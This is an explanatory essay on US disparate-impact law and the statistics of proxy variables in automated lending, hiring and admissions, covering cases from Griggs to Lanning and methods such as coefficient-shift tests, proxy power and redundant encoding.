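# Justifying Race-, Sex- and Age-Correlated Variables in Automated Lending, Hiring and Admissions: Business Necessity, Less Discriminatory Alternatives and Narrow Tailoring

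## Two kinds of discrimination and the three-step test

American civil rights law limits the grounds on which a bank may refuse a loan, an employer a job, or a college a place. Many of these institutions now make these decisions wholly or partly with statistical models. Suppose a bank uses one to choose who gets a mortgage. The model has no field for race, but it has one for the applicant's postcode, which carries a good deal of information about race because many American neighbourhoods are still mostly white or mostly Black. The bank approves 60 percent of its white applicants and 40 percent of its Black applicants.

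Federal law does not ban the use of postcodes outright. Whether the bank has broken the law depends on why it uses the postcode, whether the postcode helps predict repayment, and whether another method would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap. The same problem arises whenever a model contains a variable that tracks a forbidden one. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives the examples of a lending algorithm that rejects applicants for having attended a particular high school and a promotion algorithm that leaves out sex but penalises employees who take more paternity leave.

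A protected class is a group defined by a trait that the law forbids as a basis for decisions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin. A later statute added age for workers forty and over.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, whether openly or in disguise. A bank that demands a larger deposit from Black applicants and a bank that marks down certain postcodes because Black families live there are both engaging in disparate treatment. Disparate impact is an unjustified difference in outcomes between groups caused by a rule that is neutral on its face, and the plaintiff need not prove a bad motive. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Two banks could use the same postcode-based model and approve the same applicants, yet one could be liable for disparate treatment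 because its managers chose the postcodes for their racial make-up, while the other, which chose them to predict defaults, could be liable only for disparate impact.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The Supreme Court created the second kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965 the company openly confined its Black workers to one department, Labor, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four operating departments. When it dropped that policy, it required workers to have a high school diploma to leave Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later it let existing workers without a diploma transfer if they passed a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. The pass marks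 were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

None of these rules mentioned race, and the lower courts found that the company had not adopted them in order to discriminate. It paid two-thirds of the tuition for workers who went back to finish high school. But in the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. When another employer used a battery of tests that included the same two, 58 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 6 percent of Black candidates.

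The Court ruled 8–0 for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The racial gap would not have been enough to condemn the diploma and test requirements if the company had shown that they measured ability to do the jobs, but the justices found no such connection. The company had made no serious study of the requirements. A vice-president testified that it had simply judged that they would improve the quality of its workforce. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do the work satisfactorily, and those without diplomas were promoted almost exactly in proportion to their numbers.

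Lawyers still disagree about what *Griggs* established. On the broader reading, an unjustified impact is a wrong in itself. The Justice Department takes a narrower view in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. The Department contends that a disparity should create liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest hidden intent. Otherwise, it argues, employers will hire by race to avoid lawsuits, and the government may not push private firms into discrimination that the Constitution bars the government itself from practicing. It concludes that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, citing Duke Power's segregated past and when the company introduced the tests.

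That is a fair point about the facts, but it is hard to reconcile with the judgment. The Court accepted the finding of no discriminatory purpose and still held the company liable, because "absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" practices unrelated to the ability to do the job. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, a group of former agency leaders also objected that the Justice Department relies heavily on a 2009 concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. The department's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts.

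### The three steps

*Griggs* established disparate-impact liability and the business-necessity defence. In 1975 the Court added that a worker could still win by pointing to a less discriminatory method, and in 1991 Congress wrote the whole sequence into Title VII. The Court described much the same sequence for housing in 2015, so the mortgage example can illustrate it.

At the first step, the plaintiffs must show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. A difference in approval rates alone is not enough. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants apply, and the bank approves 600 and 400. The plaintiffs' expert reruns the model without the postcode, and it approves 580 and 460. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 12, so the postcode accounts for 8 points. The other 12 come from elsewhere in the model, perhaps from income or savings, which the plaintiffs would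 have to challenge separately. The inputs of real models usually interact, which makes their effects harder to separate. In employment cases, Congress lets plaintiffs treat a whole decision process as one practice if they can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

If the plaintiffs succeed, the burden moves to the bank, which loses unless it can show business necessity, meaning that the practice serves a legitimate need, in this case predicting who will repay. In employment, the statute requires the practice to be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", but there is disagreement about how demanding this standard is.

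If the bank shows necessity, the burden returns to the plaintiffs, who can still win by proving that the bank refused to adopt an available less discriminatory alternative. This means another method that serves the same need with a smaller disparity. The plaintiffs might show, for instance, that the bank could have replaced the postcode with past rent payments, predicted defaults equally well, and approved 590 white and 470 Black applicants.

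Who carries the burden of proof at each step matters because models produce ambiguous evidence, and the side with the burden loses a tie. In 1989, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the Supreme Court held that an employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the worker had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress reversed that in 1991 and made the employer prove necessity, but it kept the *Wards Cove* rule that plaintiffs must identify the specific practice that causes the disparity.

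### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

To measure a disparity, plaintiffs usually start with the selection rate, the number of people chosen divided by the number who applied. For the bank, the rates are 600/1,000, or 60 percent, and 400/1,000, or 40 percent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.67.

Four federal agencies, the EEOC among them, adopted a rule of thumb for such ratios in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978). If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, the agencies will generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. Four-fifths of 60 percent is 48 percent, so the bank falls short by 80 approvals. The figures in *Griggs* would have failed by a much wider margin: 12 over 34 is 0.35, and 6 over 58 is 0.10. (The Guidelines concern employment. Analysts of lending borrow the ratio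 because it is easy to compute.)

The four-fifths rule is not the legal test and is a poor substitute for it. Congress put no number in Title VII, and the Guidelines provide that a smaller difference may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The ratio also takes no account of how many people applied. If only ten white and ten Black applicants had come to the bank, and it had approved six and four, the ratio would again be 0.67. Yet if every applicant had the same even chance of approval, a gap at least that wide in either direction would occur about half the time. With a thousand applicants in each group, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the same difference in rates. The rule can also pass a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Approval rates of 60 and 50 percent give a ratio of 0.83, which passes, but with a thousand applicants in each group, a gap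 that wide would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 trials.

The answer can also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. A bank that approves 98 percent of white applicants and 90 percent of Black applicants has a comfortably high approval ratio of 0.92, but it turns down Black applicants five times as often as white applicants.

Someone must also decide whom to count. The diploma figures in *Griggs* covered all men in North Carolina, but a company's applicants may differ considerably from the state's population, particularly if a well-known requirement has kept some people from applying.

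Even a sound measurement settles only the first step. A bank with a ratio of 0.5 can win if it proves necessity and the plaintiffs have no better alternative to offer, and a bank with a ratio of 0.85 can lose. So it matters little whether the rule survives. The EEOC has moved to rescind its part of the Guidelines, and the National Law Review reports a planned effective date of January 2027, but an agency cannot repeal a statute Congress enacted in 1991.

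### Where the Constitution comes in

The three-step test comes from statutes, which can bind private banks and employers, while the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds only governments. When a government classifies people by race, the courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that it is pursuing a compelling goal and that the classification is narrowly tailored, meaning that it fits the goal closely and that no workable race-neutral method would do. A private college that takes federal money faces the same standard, because Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers recipients of federal funds and the Supreme Court reads it as forbidding the racial classifications that the Constitution forbids to a state. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court found that Harvard, a private university, and the University of North Carolina, a public one, had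 both violated Title VI, and that North Carolina had also violated the Constitution, as Somin and Blevins (2023) of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group opposed to racial preferences, explain. Strict scrutiny also reverses the burden on alternatives, since a college that classifies by race must show that no workable race-neutral method exists, whereas in an impact case the plaintiff must find the better method.

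Strict scrutiny does not apply to a neutral rule merely because the rule has unequal results. In the leading case, *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police force challenged a written test of verbal ability that they failed more often than white applicants did. The Supreme Court held that a neutral law serving a proper purpose is not unconstitutional simply because it burdens one race more than another. Challengers must show that the government acted with a discriminatory purpose. Poverty and race overlap in America, and Justice Byron White worried that a ban on unequal effects would put in doubt a range of taxes, welfare rules and licensing requirements that weigh more on the poor.

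White accepted that a lopsided result can be evidence of discriminatory purpose, and sometimes strong evidence. He also acknowledged that judges review an employer's reasons more searchingly under Title VII than they review a government's under the Constitution. Congress was free to go further than the Constitution required, and it had done so. Because protection against disparate impact comes from Congress rather than the Constitution, it extends only as far as the statutes that provide it.

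The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, as does the Fair Housing Act for home loans. Title VII and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act cover hiring, and Title VI covers admissions at federally funded schools. Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination. Agency regulations extended the impact test to schools, but the Justice Department rescinded its own impact regulations in December 2025, as the Office of Legal Counsel notes. Following an April 2025 executive order, federal agencies stopped applying the impact test during 2025 and 2026. The Federal Trade Commission did so in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

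## What makes a variable a proxy, and how strong a proxy it is

A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected trait and affects the decision. Most of what a lender or college records about an applicant does both to some degree. Fagan cites average credit scores of 734 for white Americans and 677 for Black Americans, and lenders routinely use credit scores. So knowing only that a variable is a proxy seldom helps. To compare two models, a court needs some idea of how strong each model's proxies are, and the methods for measuring that can give badly wrong results.

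### Perfect, near-perfect and partial substitutes

A perfect substitute reveals the trait in every case. If a bank deleted marital status from its files but kept a tax code that all divorced people have and nobody else has, its model would work exactly as before. Perfect substitutes are rare, and the law allows them for sex or age in some circumstances.

Some substitutes are asymmetric, meaning they work in only one direction. Fagan's example is a foreign accent as a substitute for national origin. If everyone who speaks English with a foreign accent comes from abroad, then an accent always indicates foreign birth, but the lack of one does not indicate American birth, because some people from abroad speak no English.

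A perfect substitute would be rare in real data, and Fagan thinks a near-perfect one more likely. He points out that many people born overseas learn unaccented English from American parents or teachers. This weakens only the inference from birthplace to accent. The inference from accent to birthplace fails for people born in the United States who grew up speaking another language.

A percentage describing a proxy's strength can measure either the share of people with the trait who belong to the group or the share of the group who have the trait. Fagan imagines a university that routinely rejects applicants with accents, where accent substitutes for national origin 95 percent of the time. That figure could mean either. Suppose 100 of the university's 1,000 applicants come from abroad. If 40 applicants have accents and 38 of them come from abroad, 95 percent of applicants with accents are foreign-born,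 but the policy misses 62 of the 100 foreign-born applicants. If instead 95 of the 100 have accents, and so do 95 American-born applicants, the policy rejects nearly everyone from abroad, but only half of the applicants with accents are foreign-born.

Fagan argues that a near-perfect substitute for a protected trait also helps to prove intent. The more obvious the link, the harder it is to believe the university overlooked it, especially if it kept using the variable after someone pointed the link out.

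Partial proxies are far more common than perfect ones. They track the trait imperfectly and may also carry information relevant to the goal, as income, postcode and undergraduate major do. Analysts often describe the strength of the link with R-squared, the share of the variation in one variable that a statistical model accounts for using others. Accent strength would be a partial proxy for national origin if it accounted for 22 percent of the variation, to use Fagan's figure, whereas a perfect proxy would account for 100 percent.

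A variable can also be a perfect proxy for some people and a weak one for others. Fagan imagines a college where an applicant's high school reveals race for the 20 percent of applicants who attended segregated schools, but reveals little about the race of the rest. The example is realistic, since a 2022 government report he cites found that 14 percent of American pupils attend schools where almost everyone is of the same race or ethnicity. An average over all applicants would understate how strong a proxy high school is for that 20 percent.

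### Association and influence

A variable's association with a protected trait is a property of the population, while its influence on the decision is a property of the model, and people often confuse the two. A bank might record which languages its applicants speak, which closely tracks national origin, but give the answer no weight, so the variable would not affect who gets a loan. A record of missed payments might strongly influence the decision yet have no association with race in some populations.

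Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define a proxy as a portion of a model that correlates with the protected trait and also causally affects the output. A portion can combine several inputs, so inputs that are not proxies individually can form one together. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) proposes a similar definition but restricts only some proxies. Its procedure finds the parts of a model that meet the definition, and a human authority then judges which are inappropriate.

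A lender that screens its inputs only by their correlation with a protected trait ignores how much each input affects the score. Suppose postcode has a correlation of 0.5 with race but can move an applicant's score by only 2 points, while income has a correlation of 0.3 and can move it by 100. The screen would rank postcode above income, even though income would probably account for much more of the score gap between racial groups.

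Even together, the two properties do not explain why a variable predicts the outcome, and finding out takes a further test. Income might predict repayment because people with more money find it easier to pay, or partly because income is correlated with race, and race with something else that affects repayment, such as family wealth.

### The divorce example and the coefficient-shift test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. Fagan imagines a bank whose model leaves out marital status and predicts default from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint bank accounts they hold. Each variable accounts for half of the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the predictive power of both variables falls to zero, because they predicted default only by tracking divorce.

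A table with invented numbers shows how this happens. It covers 1,000 divorced and 1,000 married borrowers and, for simplicity, only the surname variable.

| | Changed surname | Did not change surname |
|---|---|---|
| Divorced | 80 of 800 defaulted (10%) | 20 of 200 defaulted (10%) |
| Married | 4 of 100 defaulted (4%) | 36 of 900 defaulted (4%) |
| All borrowers | 84 of 900 defaulted (9.3%) | 56 of 1,100 defaulted (5.1%) |

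A bank that looks only at the bottom row finds that people who changed their surname default more often, by 4.2 percentage points. Within each marital group the difference is zero. In regression terms, the bank first fits

default = a + b × (surname change),

and gets b = 4.2 points. It then fits

default = a′ + b′ × (surname change) + c × (divorced),

and gets b′ = 0 and c = 6 points. The coefficient-shift test looks at the change from b to b′. Here the whole coefficient disappears, so surname change is purely a stand-in for divorce. Had b′ come out at 3, most of the variable's predictive power would have been its own.

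This test does not work on Fagan's own numbers if they are taken literally. He supposes that the two variables together account for 100 percent of the variation in default, and that marital status alone also accounts for 100 percent. In a linear regression, that is possible only if marital status is an exact combination of the other two. There is then no way to tell how much each of the three contributes, because any split fits the data equally well. This is a weakness of the method, which works on imperfect proxies, like the one in the table, but fails on a perfect substitute.

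Fagan completes the example by replacing the two offending variables with military service, which he assumes is unrelated to marital status yet accounts for all the variation in default. He concedes in a note that finding such a variable is unlikely. On his figures it is impossible, because two variables that each fully account for the same outcome must be correlated.

If a variable's coefficient falls to zero when a trait is added to the model, the variable adds nothing to the prediction once the trait is known. This does not show that the trait causes default. Marital status, for example, may predict default only because divorce often halves a household's income. If the statistician added a good measure of income, the coefficient on divorce might also fall to zero.

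### Keeping the variable and removing the proxy effect

Banning every variable whose coefficient shifts when the protected trait is added to the model would discard much useful information. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose keeping the variables but removing the part of their weight that comes from their correlation with the trait. The analyst fits the model with the trait included, then scores people with every coefficient except the trait's.

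Suppose a bank's full regression gives

default risk in percent = 12 − 0.1 × (income in thousands of dollars) + 6 × (divorced).

If the bank had left marital status out, the weight on income might have been −0.13, because low income would have been partly a proxy for divorce. Under Pope and Sydnor's method, the bank uses −0.1, the weight on income among people of the same marital status. If half the borrowers are divorced, it can add 3 points to everyone's score to keep the average prediction correct. For the borrowers in the table, the weight on surname change would be zero, so the variable would drop out automatically.

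Pope and Sydnor tested the method on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, an American programme for unemployed workers. They report that it can eliminate proxy effects while predicting better than a ban on the contentious variables would. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) suggest that regulators could require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables.

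Fagan, citing Altenburger and Ho (2019), notes that the method often assumes the protected trait is independent of the other predictors, an assumption that fails when proxies are strong. He also cites Talia Gillis's finding that pervasive correlations make the separated effects unstable, so a slightly different sample could give noticeably different weights. Both problems get worse as the number of variables grows. The bank must also know each borrower's protected trait to fit the model, and lawyers disagree about whether it may use that information.

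### Testing insurers' prices

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (May 2026), Huang and Hooker applied the coefficient-shift test to 34 car insurers in Illinois. They used quotes that the news organisation ProPublica had gathered in 923 postcodes for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents. Most residents were non-white in 104 of the postcodes.

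For each insurer, Huang and Hooker regressed price on average insurance losses in the postcode. They then added a yes-or-no variable for whether the postcode had a non-white majority and measured how much the coefficient on losses changed. They flagged an insurer if the change was statistically significant and exceeded 10 percent of the original coefficient. Sixteen insurers met both conditions, with changes of 10.2 to 22.2 percent. The other 18 had significant changes of less than 10 percent.

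The standard formula would have flagged none of them. It treats the two regressions as separate samples and adds up their margins of error. But both regressions use the same prices, which contain no randomness because an insurer's algorithm always returns the same quote for the same driver. Most of the error is shared by both coefficients and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Huang and Hooker's corrected margin of error was on average 92 percent smaller. For one insurer, Farmers Automobile, the test statistic for the 22.2 percent shift rose from 1.07 to 12.59, against a threshold of 1.645.

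The statistical correction matters, but the result is weaker evidence of proxy discrimination than it appears. Huang and Hooker had access to only one rating variable, the loss figure. This was a state-wide regulator's aggregate for 2012 to 2014, whereas each insurer has its own private estimate of risk. They acknowledge that the 10 percent threshold was their own judgement.

A more basic difficulty is that they regressed prices, whereas the bank in Fagan's example regressed defaults. Suppose a lender sets interest rates from surname change alone, charging 7 percent to anyone who has changed surname and 5 percent to everyone else. Regressing the rate on surname change gives a coefficient of 2 points, and adding marital status leaves it at 2, because surname change already fully determines the rate. The lender therefore passes the test even though it relies entirely on a proxy. When analysts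 run the test on prices, a shift in the coefficient indicates that prices vary with race in ways the tested variable does not capture. To find out whether a variable predicts risk only through race, they need data on actual claims or defaults.

Huang and Hooker's simpler comparison is more persuasive. After they controlled for the loss figure and for location in Chicago, all 34 insurers charged $34 to $158 more a year in postcodes with a non-white majority. An unmeasured difference in risk might explain part of that gap, but the finding does not depend on the choice of proxy.

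### Measuring proxy power

The coefficient-shift test assesses one variable at a time. Fagan proposes a single measure for a whole model, its "proxy power", which is how much of the model's prediction a protected trait explains indirectly through the other variables. Between two equally accurate models, he would have the law favour the one with less proxy power.

Fagan illustrates the idea with a 2018 study by Tobias Berg and colleagues of about 250,000 purchases on credit at a German online shop. A customer's "digital footprint", such as the type of device, the email provider and the time of day, predicted default better than a credit bureau score did. Customers on Android phones defaulted 1.79 percent of the time and customers on Mac computers 0.69 percent. None of these variables records race, but in America they would probably correlate with it through income. In Fagan's hypothetical,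 a digital-footprint model and a credit-score model both predict repayment with 95 percent accuracy, but their proxy power for race is 0.05 and 0.08 respectively. The digital-footprint model is then the less discriminatory alternative.

He offers two ways to calculate such figures. One multiplies each variable's association with race by its importance in explaining the outcome, then adds up the products. The other, which he presents as a simple and sometimes accurate alternative, compares the model's R-squared before and after adding race. If adding race raises a digital-footprint model's R-squared from 65 to 70 percent, the model's proxy power is 5 percent.

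The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose race explains 20 percent of the variation in repayment, and a variable X, unrelated to race, explains another 20 percent. One lender uses only an exact stand-in for race, and another uses only X. Their models are equally accurate, so we should be able to choose between them using Fagan's comparison.

| Model | R-squared | Association × importance | Rise in R-squared when race is added |
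|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stand-in for race | 20% | 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 | 0 points |
| X only | 20% | 0 × 0.20 = 0 | 20 points |
| Both | 40% | 0.20 + 0 = 0.20 | 0 points |

Under the R-squared method, the disguised race model has no proxy power and the model that ignores race has a great deal. The product method gives the opposite result, which is correct. Suppose half the applicants were white and half Black, and each lender approved the better-scoring half. The lender using the disguised race model would approve everyone of one race and nobody of the other, while the lender using the model that ignores race would approve equal shares of both.

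The same thing happens in less extreme cases. The rise in R-squared measures what race could add to the model's predictions, and race adds less when the model already contains a closer substitute for it. Suppose race alone explains 20 percent of the variation in repayment, and a variable predicts repayment only because it tracks race. If the variable's correlation with race is 0.5, it explains 5 percent of the variation, and adding race raises R-squared by 15 percentage points. If the correlation is 0.9, adding race raises R-squared by only 3.8 points.

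Fagan cautions that R-squared can mislead when the model is biased and tends to be higher in models with many variables. These cautions concern the figure's accuracy, not its direction. The error also affects his proposed cap, under which a lender could stop looking for a better model once adding race raised R-squared by no more than, say, 5 percentage points. The lender with the exact stand-in for race would already meet the cap, because adding race would not raise R-squared. The digital-footprint comparison is affected too. If 0.05 and 0.08 are sums of products, the digital-footprint model relies less on race, but if they are rises in R-squared, it may just contain a better substitute for race.

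The product method ranks the two lenders correctly, but Fagan describes it as potentially inaccurate. It does not distinguish between a variable like surname change, which predicts default only through the protected trait, and one like income, which is correlated with race but also bears directly on repayment. A coefficient-shift test on defaults would separate the two. The product method also scores variables one by one, so it can count the same information twice when variables overlap, and it can miss what they reveal in combination. Suppose "yes" is equally common among Black and white applicants on each of two yes-or-no variables, but the two variables always agree for Black applicants and always differ for white applicants. Each variable has zero association with race, so the products add up to zero, even though the two variables together reveal every applicant's race.

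### Redundant encoding

Many weak proxies can together amount to a strong one. Suppose there are 25 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, each true of 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, and otherwise unrelated. A guess at an applicant's group based on one fact would be right 60 percent of the time, while a guess based on which group most of the 25 facts point to would be right about 85 percent of the time. Removing one fact would lower that only to about 84 percent. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, and it is the main reason why deleting race from a dataset, or deleting race and postcode, may change little.

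Real datasets vary widely in how well they predict protected traits. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a protected trait from all the other information in eight standard test cases. They measured how often each model would rank a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for sex was 0.93 in a set of American census records and 0.998 in chest X-rays. It was 0.79 for whether a German borrower was over 25, and 0.68 for ethnicity in a different set of census records.

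They then tested whether the strength of proxies affects decisions. To imitate biased past records, they changed favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones for members of the disadvantaged group and trained models on the result. Where proxies were strong, the models reproduced the bias. In the census records where sex was easy to guess, the gap between men and women in the share of deserving people whom the model recognised rose from 8 to 55 percentage points when all the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes were changed. In the records where ethnicity was hard to guess, the gap between ethnic groups rose only from 5 to 9 points. Removing the strongest proxies one after another reduced the effect of the biased records, so deleting proxies can work, but many may have to be deleted.

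Removing a single proxy can even increase discrimination. In an artificial example in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), two variables both tracked group membership, and the outcome depended mainly on whether they agreed. They agreed for 75 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other, so their agreement was nearly neutral between the groups. But each variable alone was distributed very differently in the two groups. Deleting one variable and retraining the model on the rest raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0 to 24.8 percent.

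Some combinations of variables reveal a trait only in particular circumstances. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, examined a well-known set of German credit records in which no woman was both single and borrowing for a car, so any single applicant for a car loan was a man. A model rated one applicant a good risk partly because he was single and wanted a car loan. Sex was not among the reasons for the rating, but in those records the reasons could apply only to men. The rule comes from one dataset, however, and would no longer hold if a single woman applied for a car loan.

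### Proxies that reveal race for only a few people

A variable that identifies a small group with near certainty can have a low correlation with race overall, as with the segregated high schools. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for such variables. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lender that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

The test measures what Sharma calls proxy capacity. The analyst divides a variable's values into regions, such as ten income bands with equal numbers of people, and calculates the protected group's share of the people in each region. The highest of these shares is the variable's proxy capacity. The variable counts as a proxy if its proxy capacity reaches a threshold.

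A fixed threshold would treat small and large groups very differently. If the test required a band to be 95 percent Black, it would require far more evidence in a population that is 3 percent Black than in one that is 50 percent Black. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of evidence instead. This is the Bayes factor, B, which is how many times likelier a member of the group is than a non-member to fall in the band. If the group's share of the population is π, the threshold is

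T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With the Bayes factor B set at 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up half the population, 83 percent for one that makes up a fifth, and 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent. A fixed 95 percent threshold would require a Bayes factor of about 614 for the 3 percent group.

Sharma compared the test with five standard measures of association on 10,000 artificial records. In one case, group members were concentrated in a narrow band of an otherwise uninformative variable. At the highest setting, proxy capacity was 0.91, while the ordinary correlation was 0.02. In another, a value shared by only 1 percent of people strongly indicated membership, and proxy capacity was 0.92, while the correlation was 0.19. On real census records, the test identified China, India and Vietnam as countries of birth that reveal Asian race. Mutual information, a common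 general-purpose measure, scored the United States higher than any of them.

Sharma's test is clearly better than correlation at finding local proxies, but it measures only association. Sharma deliberately leaves the outcome out of the test, so the result does not depend on what a model does with the variable. Someone must also choose the threshold, B, which Sharma sets at 19 in the artificial tests and 3 on real data. One suggestion is to calculate the Bayes factors of variables that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, and use them as reference points. That would make the test consistent, but it would build existing judgements into the threshold.

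Lenders rarely know their applicants' race and usually estimate it from surname and address. Errors in these estimates pull the measured shares towards the average, and Sharma shows how to lower the threshold to compensate. In one example, a band that is 95 percent group members appears to be 86 percent. The correction fails when the variable being tested was also used to estimate race, so a bank that infers race from addresses cannot use this method to measure how well postcodes reveal race.

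Sharma offers an alternative to deleting variables that fail. A second model calculates a correction for each person from the other variables, and the lender adds it to the offending variable so that no band stands out. Sharma tried this on Californian census records, predicting who earned over $50,000. Low education was a sign of belonging to the census category "some other race alone", which covered 11.7 percent of people overall but 29 percent in the most revealing band. Deleting education lowered the model's accuracy score from 0.896 to 0.887. Corrected versions lowered the 29 percent to between 14 and 24 percent and kept between 51 and 89 percent of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Adding random noise to the variable was much less efficient.

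However, the lender's model receives the corrected variable together with all the variables used to correct it. Since the correction is a fixed calculation from those variables, a flexible enough model could in principle work out the correction and subtract it to recover the original. The complete set of inputs therefore reveals as much about race as before. Sharma claims only to reduce what each variable reveals by itself, and accepts that several variables can each pass the test and still identify a group together. For those combinations, the paper relies on measuring disparate impact.

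## Business necessity: what a lender or employer must show

A model that relies on strong proxies for race, sex or age can still be lawful if the lender or employer proves business necessity. Judges have disagreed since the 1970s about how closely a variable must serve a legitimate business need. Statistical models make this harder to judge, because the company chooses what its model predicts, and a model will usually predict its target at least a little.

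### Proof that a test predicts performance

Duke Power lost *Griggs* partly because it had never studied whether its tests measured ability to do the jobs. The employer in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) had done a study, but a hasty one. Albemarle ran a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, and required applicants for its skilled lines of work to pass two general ability tests, which had a racially unequal effect. Four months before the trial, it hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests, which means checking scores against job performance. He spent half a day at the plant. Supervisors then ranked 105 workers against their colleagues, and the company compared the rankings with the workers' test scores.

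In Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody, the Supreme Court held that an employer must use professionally acceptable methods to show that a test is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior". Albemarle's study did not meet this standard. One test correlated significantly with supervisors' rankings of workers in only three of eight lines of work, and nobody could tell what qualities the supervisors had in mind when they ranked people. The study concentrated on jobs near the top of each line, although the company used the tests to screen people for jobs at the bottom. All the workers studied were experienced and all but four were white, whereas the applicants were mostly inexperienced and many were not white. The equivalent faults in an automated system would be a vague label and a training sample unlike the people the model scores.

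*Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) concerned traits that anyone can measure accurately. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Dianne Rawlinson, a graduate who had studied correctional psychology, did not meet the weight minimum. Together the two minimums excluded about 41 percent of American women and less than 1 percent of men. The state argued that guards need strength and that bigger people tend to be stronger.

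The justices accepted that strength might be a genuine requirement, but Alabama had offered no evidence of how much strength the job took or how well height and weight indicated it. If the state wanted to select for strength, they said, it could adopt and validate a test that "measures strength directly".

### How close the fit must be

The Court relaxed the standard in *Wards Cove* (1989). The companies ran salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska, where they filled the unskilled cannery jobs mainly with Filipino and Alaska Native workers and the better-paid jobs mainly with white workers. The cannery workers challenged several practices, including a preference for relatives and the use of separate hiring channels for the two kinds of job. The majority left the burden of persuasion on the workers. It also held that a practice need not be essential, as long as it serves "in a significant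 way, the legitimate employment goals of the employer".

When Congress gave the burden back to employers in 1991, it did not define "job related" or "business necessity". It said it was codifying the Supreme Court's use of those terms in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*, but those decisions are inconsistent. In *Dothard*, the Court wrote of qualities essential to effective job performance. Two years later, in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer*, it accepted a transit agency's refusal to hire methadone users even for jobs with no bearing on safety. The majority reasoned that the rule significantly served the agency's goals, even if those goals did not require it. Judges can therefore cite *Dothard* for a strict standard or *Beazer* for a lenient one.

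The appeals courts have divided over how an employer must justify a cutoff score. In *Lanning v. SEPTA*, Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 12 percent of women passed, compared with almost 60 percent of men. The authority argued, roughly, that fitter officers are better officers. In 1999 the Third Circuit rejected that reasoning and held that a cutoff score must measure the "minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job in question". The same year, the Ninth Circuit upheld the pass marks on a basic skills test for California teachers because the trial judge had reasonably found that they reflected "reasonable judgments" about the minimum skill teachers need.

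Employers can meet even the strict reading. At the second trial in *Lanning*, the authority produced evidence that people who passed the run met the standards for police tasks 70 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 20 percent for people who failed it. The appeals court upheld the test in 2002. Five years later the same court adapted its standard to rules that predict risk. A company driving disabled passengers for the authority had dismissed a trainee, Douglas El, over a murder conviction some 40 years old. The judges thought "minimum qualifications" made little sense for such a rule, so they required evidence that the policy accurately separated applicants who posed an unacceptable risk from those who did not. El lost because he offered no expert to rebut the authority's.

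*El* is the closest of these cases to a lender's default model, and a strict reading of *Lanning* would also require the lender to justify its cutoff. A bank that breaks even on borrowers with an 8 percent chance of default might refuse anyone above 4 percent. Even if its model were accurate and the lower cutoff reduced defaults, the bank would have to explain why it turned away the borrowers in between.

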